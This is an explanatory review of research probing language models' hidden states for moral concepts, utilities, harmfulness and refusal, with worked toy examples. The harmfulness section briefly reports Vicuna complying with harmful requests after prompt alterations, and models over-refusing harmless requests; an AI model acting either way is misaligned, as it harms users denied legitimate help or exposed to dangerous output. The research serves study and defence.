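# Probing language models for representations of moral concepts and ethical theories

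## Hidden states, probes and credences over moral theories

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. When someone asks one whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary, the model turns the question into long lists of numbers, transforms them dozens of times and produces an answer. Researchers study whether these intermediate numbers carry information about right and wrong, or about harm and well-being, and whether a model processes moral rules differently from good and bad outcomes. A more ambitious question is whether any of these numbers amount to a degree of belief in a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

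Researchers cannot settle this from a model's printed answer alone, because many different internal processes could produce the same words, so they need models whose internals they can inspect. Most of the work dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. The models studied have between 1 and 72 billion parameters.

### Reading and steering a hidden state

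Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain how a language model processes text using the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an initial vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" gains information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. From the last token's vector after the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "aardvark".

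A hidden state is the model's vector for one token after a given layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the attention and neural-network blocks have added to it so far. The hidden state has several thousand entries in the models Sadeghi and Becker study. They read it at the last token of a text, where attention can draw on all the preceding words.

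A single entry of a hidden state rarely has an identifiable meaning, so researchers look for a direction, which is a vector in the space of hidden states along which some property varies. They have two common ways to find one.

The simpler way is to average the hidden states of texts that have the property (μ₁) and of texts that lack it (μ₀), then take the difference, v = μ₁ − μ₀. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that averaging over many samples cancels out variation unrelated to the property. This works only if the two groups are alike in other respects. If all the texts about wrongdoing are also longer, for example, v will also reflect length.

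The other way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden state as its input. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, use the standard logistic form:

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, y is the label (for example, 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "permissible"), w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The dot product w·h is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. The weight vector w can then serve as a direction, as it does in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), which compares the two methods.

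They need not agree. Suppose that hidden states had just two entries, and that six texts produced these:

| Length of text | Permissible act | Wrong act |
|---|---|---|
| Short | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Medium | (3, 4) | (5, 4) |
| Long | (6, 7) | (8, 7) |

The means are (3, 4) and (5, 4), so v = (2, 0). Reading along v therefore uses only the first entry, with a cut-off at 4, halfway between the means. This classifies four of the six texts correctly. The long permissible text scores 6 and is classed as wrong, while the short text about a wrong act scores 2 and is classed as permissible, because length affects the first entry more than the moral difference does. A probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels length and gives every permissible act −1 and every wrong act +1. After σ, the probabilities of "wrong" are about 0.27 and 0.73, so the probe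 classifies all six texts correctly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a similar case in real models, where two groups of hidden states overlap considerably along the line through their means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

Researchers can also use a direction to steer the model. While the model runs, they replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the state for the medium permissible text moves from (3, 4) to (5, 4), the same state that the medium text about a wrong act produced. If the model's verdict then changes to "wrong", the direction affects the verdict. With α = 10, the state becomes (23, 4), far from anything in the table, and a change in the answer would be hard to interpret. Strong steering can also break a model's output in general. Sadeghi and Becker guard against this by comparing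 directions at strengths that produce side effects of the same size, measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

The toy example also suggests why a good direction for reading may be a poor one for steering. Steering along (1, −1) lowers the second entry, even though the two groups have the same average there and the probe uses that entry only to cancel length. Sadeghi and Becker tested the point on truthfulness and sentiment, not on morality, in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than those that worked best for probing. A probe may also decode something that the model never uses.

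Ablation removes the part of each state that lies along v instead of adding to it. This turns both (3, 4) and (5, 4) into (0, 4), so the two medium texts become indistinguishable at that point in the model. If the model still gives them different verdicts, it must be using information from somewhere else, perhaps from another token. Researchers also use "ablation" to mean switching off a whole component, such as an attention block.

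Both the table and the methods assume that a property varies along a straight line, but it may not. Using their own two-dimensional example, Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a model could distinguish truth from falsity in ways that no simple difference at one layer would reveal. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

### A lie that saves a life

An ethical theory is a general account of what makes acts right. Philosophers usually sort such theories into three families, which an old case helps to distinguish. A frightened man runs into a house and begs the householder to hide him. His pursuer comes in with a drawn sword, demands to know whether the man is there, and threatens to kill the householder too if he gets no answer. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, traces the case back to the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon,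 but Immanuel Kant made it famous in an essay published in 1797.

Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Its best-known form is utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the classic version as the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone equally. On this view, the householder ought to lie if the lie will save the man and do little other harm. Some consequentialists also count false belief as bad in itself, which weighs against every successful lie, but saving a life can outweigh it.

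Deontology judges choices by whether they conform to moral norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), its most familiar forms hold that some choices are forbidden however good their effects. In his 1797 essay, Kant notoriously argues that the householder must answer truthfully, even if that reveals the hiding place. But not all deontologists forbid this lie. Timmermann quotes an anonymous Kantian, writing before Kant's essay appeared, who thought that one not only may but must lie to the man with the sword.

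Virtue ethics starts from character. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person treats the fact that a statement would be a lie as a strong, though perhaps not overriding, reason against making it. Practical wisdom is the capacity to see which features of a situation matter most. A virtue ethicist can therefore agree with the utilitarian about this lie but reject the utilitarian's explanation.

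A verdict that a particular act is acceptable or unacceptable reveals little about the theory behind it, partly because theories that disagree in one situation can agree when the facts change. Timmermann points out that lying to protect a fugitive may backfire. If the fugitive has slipped out without the householder's knowledge, "he is not here" may send the pursuer straight to him. A utilitarian who feared this would tell the truth, as Kant would, but for a reason that Kant thought irrelevant.

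People can also be unsure which theory is correct. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and credences in rival theories sum to 1 if the theories cover all the options. Someone who thinks the only options are utilitarianism and Kant's absolute ban on lying might have a credence of 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. This differs from being certain that welfare and truthfulness both count, weighted six to four, which is a credence of 1 in a single theory with two parts. It also differs from a habit of lying in six cases out of ten.

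The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out several ways such a person could decide what to say to the man with the sword. One is to follow the theory with the highest credence, which here means lying. Another is to weigh how much is at stake according to each theory. Suppose the lie is 10 units better than the truth if utilitarianism is correct, and c units worse if Kant is. The expected advantage of lying is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × c, which is positive as long as c is below 15. However, there is no agreed way to put the two theories' units on one scale. Some philosophers, called externalists, hold that uncertainty about basic moral principles has no bearing on what one ought to do.

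Anthropic wants its Claude models to handle decisions well "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". Measuring a model's credences in moral theories could show whether training has produced such uncertainty in the model's internal states, and not just in what it writes. It could also help predict what the model would do in untested cases where the theories disagree.

The 0.73 in the toy example measures how strongly a classifier, trained separately from the language model, favours a label that a researcher supplied. It is not such a credence. Tripling w would raise it to 0.95 without changing the language model.

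### The ETHICS benchmark

Training a probe requires labelled texts, and many researchers take theirs from the ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The benchmark has more than 130,000 examples in five subsets.

| Subset | What the label records | Example | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done the act | Breaking into a building counts as wrong | 21,000 |
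| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Red hair is no reason to treat a job applicant differently | 27,000 |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits the behaviour | Holding a lift door for a running man is polite | 38,000 |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | "The dog was walked 30 minutes ago" excuses someone from walking it now | 25,000 |
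| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | A first date is more pleasant if one's mother demands text messages than if she comes along | 23,000 pairs |

Crowd workers wrote most of the scenarios, while the longer commonsense ones come from Reddit. Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those on which people disagreed, to keep clear-cut cases rather than dilemmas. For example, breaking into a building is labelled wrong on the assumption that no exception applies, such as the person being a firefighter. They also gave many examples a nearly identical counterpart with the opposite label, to make it harder for a model to succeed by relying on incidental words.

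The subsets cover less of the ethical theories than their names suggest. The utilitarian subset ranks scenarios by how pleasant they are for one person. It doesn't add up pleasantness across people or cover what anyone ought to do, so a Kantian could accept every label. The deontological subset covers everyday excuses and the duties of roles such as teacher, and a utilitarian also has good reasons to want teachers to give feedback. The design excludes cases where the theories disagree, such as a lie that saves a life. Yet Xu and colleagues, for example, treat the five subsets as five normative theories. The subsets also differ in format. Some justice items, for instance, follow the pattern "X deserves Y because of Z", so a classifier could tell subsets apart by format rather than ethical content.

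### Four things a model might represent

Claims about morality inside language models vary a good deal in strength, and it helps to arrange them as a ladder. In order of ambition, a model's hidden states might represent:

1. that a text is morally charged;
2. that the act it describes is wrong;
3. what a given theory implies about the act;
4. how far that theory is to be believed.

Evidence for one level of representation is not evidence for the next. A probe that separates theft from talk about the weather may be responding to the moral topic rather than to wrongness, since returning a lost wallet is also morally charged. A probe that separates stealing a wallet from returning one would show more, but not that the model represents any moral theory, because utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all condemn ordinary theft. That would require hidden states that encode the lie to the man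 with the sword as right under one theory and wrong under another.

The widest gap is between knowing what a theory implies and believing it. A student can correctly explain why Kant would forbid lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, and still think Kant's view absurd. A model trained on large amounts of philosophical writing could likewise represent the implications of every major theory and have no credence in any of them.

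Researchers have no agreed label for whether utilitarianism is true, although they can label a text as a description of theft and work out what classic utilitarianism implies about a well-specified case. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein exclude contested claims such as "humans have free will" from tests of a model's accuracy. Researchers who claim to have found a model's credence in a moral theory must therefore rely on other criteria, such as whether the supposed credences are coherent and guide what the model does.

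## Directions for moral acceptability, utility and harmfulness

Researchers have found directions for the acceptability of acts, the pleasantness of situations and the harmfulness of requests by contrasting texts that differ in one morally relevant respect, such as descriptions of cruel and kind acts. Scores along these directions usually match human labels well. It is harder to establish what the scores measure, because cruel acts also tend to be unpleasant, dangerous and unpopular.

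### The moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported the first "moral direction" in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They used BERT, an early model that learned by filling in missing words. They combined BERT's token vectors into one vector for the whole sentence, called a sentence embedding, whereas later studies read the hidden state at one token.

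They started from 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" and "slaughter" through "go" and "become" to "welcome" and "congratulate". They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the ten embeddings. Then they applied principal component analysis (PCA). This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, the first component, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. It needs no labels. The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the verbs, with violent verbs at one end and friendly ones at the other. Schramowski and colleagues took this component as the moral direction m and scored any phrase with embedding u by the dot product:

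score(u) = u · m

They divided every score by the largest absolute value, which belonged to "kill people", so that scores run from −1 to 1.

For comparison, 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online workers from ten countries answered yes or no to questions such as "Should I steal money?". Human scores range from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes). BERT's scores correlated with the students' at 0.78 and with the online workers' at 0.79.

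| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The score depends on more than the verb, since killing time is scored as mildly good. But eating meat scores as badly as stealing, and helping old people scores barely above zero.

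Although PCA used no labels, the choice of verbs supplied some of the information that labels would have. Schramowski and colleagues took the positive and negative verbs from the results of an earlier method for scoring morality, and added neutral ones. When they used random sets of verbs instead, the first component accounted for 14.73% of the variation on average, and its correlation with the human ratings was moderate or absent, depending on the set. So BERT's embeddings contain a direction that fits moral ratings, but its embeddings of acts do not necessarily differ mainly in morality.

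A harder test used 966 pairs of similar sentences from the commonsense part of the ETHICS benchmark. For example, the narrator shoots at a paper target in one sentence and at a person in the other. The more acceptable sentence got the higher score in 84.16% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schramowski and colleagues relate their approach to deontology because it rates acts themselves, but a utilitarian would also disapprove of killing people and approve of greeting friends.

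They also used the direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. As GPT-2 wrote, BERT scored the text so far with each likely next word added, and the filter removed words that took the score below a threshold. In several attempts at continuing a toxic opening, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time without the filter and 29% of the time with the strictest version. Because BERT did the scoring, the result isn't evidence about whether GPT-2 had a moral direction of its own. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) later applied the moral-direction method to Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese as well as English.

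### Reading utility and morality from a chat model

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, moved the search to the hidden states of chat models. Their procedure, which they compare to a brain scan, works as follows:

1. Put each scenario into a template that names the concept. For utility, the prompt tells the model to "consider the happiness" in a scenario and ends with "The happiness of the scenario is".
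2. Run the model and record the hidden state at the last token, just before the model would answer.
3. Group the scenarios into pairs, at random by default. Subtract one hidden state in each pair from the other and scale the difference to a standard length.
4. Apply PCA to the differences. The first component is the "reading vector" v. Between 5 and 128 scenarios are typically enough.
5. Use labels to decide which end of v counts as high. The score of a new text with hidden state h is then v · h.

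PCA works on unlabelled pairs because a difference and its negative lie on the same line, so the order of the scenarios doesn't matter. But the direction it finds depends on what else varies within the pairs. For the six toy states in the earlier table of short, medium and long texts, the first component over all fifteen possible pairs is about (1, 0.8), and scores along it rank the texts by length first and by wrongness only within each length. If each wrong act is paired only with the permissible act of the same length, every difference is (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and the first component is (1, 0), the moral difference alone. Zou and colleagues found that pairs which are alike apart from the concept can give better results, though random pairs were often enough. In tests on factual questions, a few of their runs did much worse than average, which they attribute to small samples that happened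 to vary in some superficial feature.

For utility, they used the utilitarian subset of ETHICS and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model. With the resulting vector, they identified the more pleasant of two scenarios in 81.0% of test pairs. For morality, they used the commonsense subset and a template about the "acceptability" of the action, and reached 85.0% accuracy. With the same procedure, they identified the more probable of two events with 92.6% accuracy and the riskier with 90.7%.

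Accuracy fell sharply when Zou and colleagues supplied the utility scenarios without the template's question about happiness. The 81% is therefore evidence that the model can assess happiness when prompted to, but weaker evidence that it does so unprompted.

The reading vector was only slightly more accurate than the model's own answers. When Zou and colleagues had LLaMA-2-Chat-13B rate the happiness of each scenario on a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high", its answers ranked 78.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 80.4% for the reading vector. The gap widened when the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from the user. The accuracy of the model's answers fell to 66.6%, and that of the vector at the last token fell to 71.7%. A reading vector at the word "happiness", a few tokens earlier in the prompt, still reached 76.9%. The user's opinion therefore affected the estimate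 of happiness in the hidden states less than it affected the model's answers.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether the utility direction affects the model's behavior, and compared five ways of finding it. They tested steering by having the model continue 250 truncated scenarios with the direction added and with it subtracted. They also removed the direction and measured how far accuracy fell. A logistic probe gave the highest accuracy but changed the model's continuations little or not at all. The difference between the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate" gave good accuracy and steered well, but removing it made no noticeable difference to accuracy. The difference of means did best overall, which fits what Sadeghi and Becker later found for truthfulness and sentiment. However, the steering test used a sentiment classifier to judge which continuation was more positive, so a direction for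 cheerful language would also pass it.

One further experiment combined several directions. Zou and colleagues define the risk of taking action a in situation s as the expected loss over the possible outcomes s′:

Risk(s, a) = E[max(0, −U(s′))]

Here U is utility, and outcomes with positive utility count as zero. The researchers had a larger model list five likely outcomes for each action, read the probability and utility of each from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, and combined them with the formula. The results correlated with the risk read from a separate risk direction, most clearly in the earlier layers. This suggests that the three directions are consistent with each other. But the researchers did the weighting and adding, so the correlation doesn't show that the model itself calculates expected losses.

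### Predicting a model's own preferences

In decision theory, "utility" has a different meaning. It is a number that summarises what an agent prefers, whether or not the agent cares about anyone's happiness. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility in this sense. They repeatedly had models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome to the choices. The fitted probability of choosing x over y is

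P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave the models each outcome on its own and recorded the hidden states. They trained linear probes on these states to predict the outcome's mean and variance, and put the predictions into the same formula. On choices held back from training, the probes' accuracy was higher in deeper layers and rose with model size, approaching that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

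The hidden state for a single outcome therefore contains much of the information needed to predict how the model will rank it against others. The labels also have an advantage over those in ETHICS because they come from the model's own choices rather than from human annotators. The probes alone don't establish Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that value systems have emerged inside the models. Most agents would prefer good news to bad, so a direction for pleasant or positive text could predict many of the choices, and it would help to know how much better the probes predict them. As with any probe, it's also possible that the model doesn't use the information when it chooses.

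### An ethics vector and foreign customs

A direction for moral acceptability depends on whose judgments supplied the labels. The labels in the commonsense part of ETHICS came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) investigated how a direction based on these labels relates to language models' mistakes about other cultures.

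They trained logistic probes on 6,658 commonsense scenarios in 12 models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and used each probe's weight vector as the model's "ethics vector". The best model, LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct, classified 82.3% of new scenarios correctly, whereas always choosing the more common label would score about 52%. On a second dataset, made up of short moral stories, it reached 92.0%. The probes usually separated the two classes best in the middle layers.

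Ramezani and Xu then tested stories about social customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest presents flowers to her host with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely the hidden state for each story aligned with the ethics vector. LLaMA-2 13B Instruct leaned more towards rejecting acceptable customs when they aligned less with the vector (r = −0.545), and more towards accepting unacceptable customs when they aligned more with it (r = 0.588). Most other models showed a similar pattern, but the Gemma-2 models largely did not. Acceptable customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia aligned best with the ethics vectors, while those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa aligned worst.

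Ramezani and Xu suggest that models judge foreign customs by a mostly Western standard of right and wrong. A simpler explanation for the correlations is that a vector that separates approved from condemned acts may pick up the model's upcoming answer. The prompt asks whether the behaviour is acceptable, so the hidden state at its end may already encode "yes" or "no".

A second experiment partly answers this objection, because the model chose between statements about customs without judging them. One question was whether people in Poland smile a lot when they meet. The correct answer was that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact, but the model chose warm smiles and steady eye contact. The wrong statements that LLaMA-2 13B Instruct chose aligned better with the ethics vector than the correct ones it passed over, by about half a standard deviation. The version without instruction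 training showed no such difference.

Ramezani and Xu also steered LLaMA-2 13B Instruct by adding the ethics vector in its middle layers. The model became less inclined to reject acceptable customs and more inclined to accept unacceptable ones. Its overall score improved because it had been rejecting too many customs. Most of these customs are matters of etiquette with little moral importance, so the vector seems to affect social approval in general. Ramezani and Xu warn against judging cultural norms on a single ethical dimension.

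### Harmfulness and refusal

To find a direction for harmfulness, researchers usually contrast dangerous requests to a chatbot with ordinary ones. Zou and colleagues applied their reading procedure to 64 requests of each kind in the chat model Vicuna-13B, and the resulting vector distinguished new harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. The vector was just as accurate when they altered the prompts in ways that often led the model to comply, so Vicuna was complying with requests that could still be identified as harmful from its hidden states.

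Such a vector is still ambiguous. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might only represent that the model is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

In a chat model's prompt, a fixed series of tokens follows the user's instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues used this format to compare the hidden state at the last token of the instruction with the one at the last token of the whole prompt. The model can use the full instruction when computing either state.

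At the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the prompt, harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. Harmfulness and refusal coincide in these clusters, so distinguishing them required looking at the model's mistakes. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted tended to lie closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped instead by whether the model went on to refuse them. The model therefore encodes harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and its decision to refuse at the last token of the prompt.

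A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless. For example, if a model declines to explain how to kill a process on a computer, its hidden state at the end of the question could still resemble those for other innocent questions, with the error arising only in the last few tokens before the answer. Zhao and colleagues say that such a model "believes" the request is harmless, by which they mean only that the hidden state is closer to the cluster for harmless requests than to the one for harmful requests.

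To test whether the harmfulness direction affects the model, researchers computed the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, taken at the end of the instruction, and added it to the hidden states for harmless requests. The models then refused the harmless requests. Adding a refusal direction had the same effect, so the refusals could not show whether the two directions differ.

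Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request harmful should then give an agreeable answer. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

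The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence, because a direction that only produced refusals would not push the model towards an agreeable word. The finding that the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No" is weaker evidence, because a direction that makes "No" more likely would do that whether or not it also changed the model's judgment of harm. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether "refusal" in this test simply meant answering "No". The authors confirmed that it did, and described the refusal direction as mainly eliciting words of refusal.

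When Zhao and colleagues retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' representation of harmfulness hardly changed. This is further evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *HARC* (2026) bases a safety training method on this distinction.

### Kinds of harm

Harmfulness may not be a single property. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace examined this in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 39 versions saved during its training. For each of seven categories of harmful prompt, they subtracted the average hidden state of harmless prompts from the average for that category.

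The seven directions were related but never merged. Those for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and other non-violent crime were close together. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy violations were furthest from the rest. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction when the model learned to follow instructions, but the differences remained in the final version.

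The evidence that the directions differ is stronger than the evidence that they share something about harm. All seven use the same set of harmless prompts as their starting point, and this alone makes them similar. Suppose that the averages for violence, privacy violations and harmless prompts were three perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that the two kinds of harm had nothing in common. Call them p, q and s. The two directions are then p − s and q − s, and their cosine similarity is

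(p − s) · (q − s) / (|p − s| |q − s|) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The similarity comes entirely from s. To remove this effect, researchers could use a different set of harmless prompts for each category, ideally about the same topics.

Maruyama and Pace also found that a high probe score can be misleading. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. It was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. The probes were evidently relying on individual words, which are enough to tell the two kinds of prompt apart even in an untrained network. When they reworded the test prompts but kept their meaning, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. The scores on the reworded prompts then rose during training, which is better evidence that the model had learned something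 about harm. An accuracy of 80 or 90% for any of the directions above is hard to interpret without a similar comparison.

### What a single number can mean

In most of the texts that researchers use, pleasantness, danger, disapproval and wrongness vary together. A direction that tracks one of them will therefore do well on labels for another. They come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Unpleasant for someone | Dangerous | Disapproved of at the time | Morally wrong, in most people's view today |
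|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firefighter enters a burning house to save a child | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A merchant sells slaves in a society that accepts slavery | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A guest uses the wrong fork at a formal dinner | No | No | Yes | No |
| A clerk takes a few cents from a rich customer, who never notices | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The firefighter and the merchant differ only in the last column, and so do the guest and the clerk. Therefore, with the values in the table, no combination of the first three properties can determine the fourth.

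The studies above show signs of such mixing. Zou and colleagues' immorality indicator also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless output, which suggests it partly tracks danger. Ramezani and Xu's ethics vector predicted verdicts about table manners and greetings. Zhao and colleagues validated their harmfulness direction by asking whether a request could cause harm, and the firefighter's act could cause harm too.

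A direction built to represent grammatical quality can track morality more closely than grammar. *Value Entanglement* (2026) built directions for moral and grammatical goodness in an OpenAI embedding model by subtracting the vectors for negative adjectives from those for positive ones. Scores on the grammar direction correlated at only 0.14 with human ratings of grammar, but at 0.68 with human ratings of morality. Moral and economic value showed no such connection, with a correlation of −0.06. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found a direction that raised the evaluation of both moral and non-moral material in 14 models, so there may also be a more general direction for evaluation.

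Finding a utility direction in a model does not show that the model is utilitarian. Classic utilitarianism ranks each available act a by the sum Σᵢ uᵢ(a), where uᵢ(a) is the balance of pleasure over pain that person i would experience if the agent did a. The direction that Zou and colleagues found supplies at best one term of one such sum. To follow the theory, a model would also have to estimate the act's effects on everyone else, compare the total with those of the alternatives, and judge what is right by the totals alone.

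Other theories reject that last requirement, but they accept that pleasure and pain exist and matter. A Kantian who wants to help a friend needs to know what would make the friend happy. Kant's householder can foresee exactly how much suffering the truth will cause and still think he must tell it. A torturer also needs an accurate idea of how much something hurts.

Utility in Mazeika and colleagues' sense is even further from utilitarianism, because almost any consistent set of preferences has a utility function. Someone who always prefers telling the truth to lying, whatever the consequences, can have one. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Utilitarians would reject that trade because they count those lives equally.

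## Whether moral content lies on one axis or several

A direction for acceptability or harmfulness ranks acts from better to worse. But people also distinguish kinds of wrong. Hitting a stranger, cheating at cards and spitting on a grave may all be wrong, but most people would give a different reason for each. Researchers have looked for such distinctions in hidden states by finding one direction for each kind of moral concern and comparing the directions.

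They take their list of concerns from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. According to this theory, moral judgment draws on several innate concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Their typical violations are, respectively, harm, cheating, betrayal, subversion, degradation and oppression. The theory also predicts that the foundations form two groups: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities. Some psychologists instead argue that all moral judgments reduce to perceptions of harm.

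A foundation is a kind of concern, not an ethical theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that a story is about betrayal and disagree about whether the betrayal was justified. A model could therefore separate all six foundations without favoring any ethical theory. The terminology can obscure this distinction. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) calls the foundations "frameworks", a word many other papers use for ethical theories, and explains the difference in a footnote.

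### Angles between directions

Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each of the six foundations at every layer of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training texts were pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair raised a moral concern, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Each probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, served as the direction for its foundation. The cosine of the angle between two such directions is simply their dot product. Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three patterns:

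- **Collapse:** the cosines are close to 1. The probes have all found the same direction, which marks a text as moral without saying which concern it raises.
- **Isolation:** the cosines are close to 0. The directions have nothing in common.
- **Integration:** the cosines lie in between. The directions share a component, but each also has a component of its own.

The result was integration. In the middle and later layers, the mean cosine was about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of 75 degrees, and every pair of foundations had a positive cosine. One way to picture this is to write each direction as

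wᵢ = √0.26 m + √0.74 uᵢ

where m is common to all six foundations, uᵢ belongs to one foundation, and all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The dot product of any two directions is then 0.26. About a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared, and three quarters is its own.

To check that the method doesn't create the shared component, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic.

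| Concepts | Contrasted with | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | A separate matched sentence for each text | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations | A separate matched sentence for each text | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One set of neutral statements for all six | 0.53 |

A shared baseline can make unrelated concepts look similar. The example of three perpendicular vectors suggested that this could apply to Maruyama and Pace's harm directions, and the last row confirms the effect in a real model.

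*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for 55 kinds of harmful request, from racial hate to employment scams, had nearly the same direction. Shah and colleagues trained the probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and contrasted every kind of request with the same ten harmless prompts. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the weight vectors' combined squared length. The shared baseline alone would not explain so high a figure, since 55 directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5 would give only 51%. But the harmless prompts also came from a different dataset, so every probe could have relied on the same difference in style. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained new probes, these were also highly accurate, so the hidden states held information separating harmful from harmless prompts beyond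 what the first 55 probes used.

The non-moral control in the table also has a weakness, because tense and topic are unrelated, whereas the six foundations all belong to one subject. Concepts from any one subject, such as six branches of cookery, might also share a component. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the shared component is moral or emotional.

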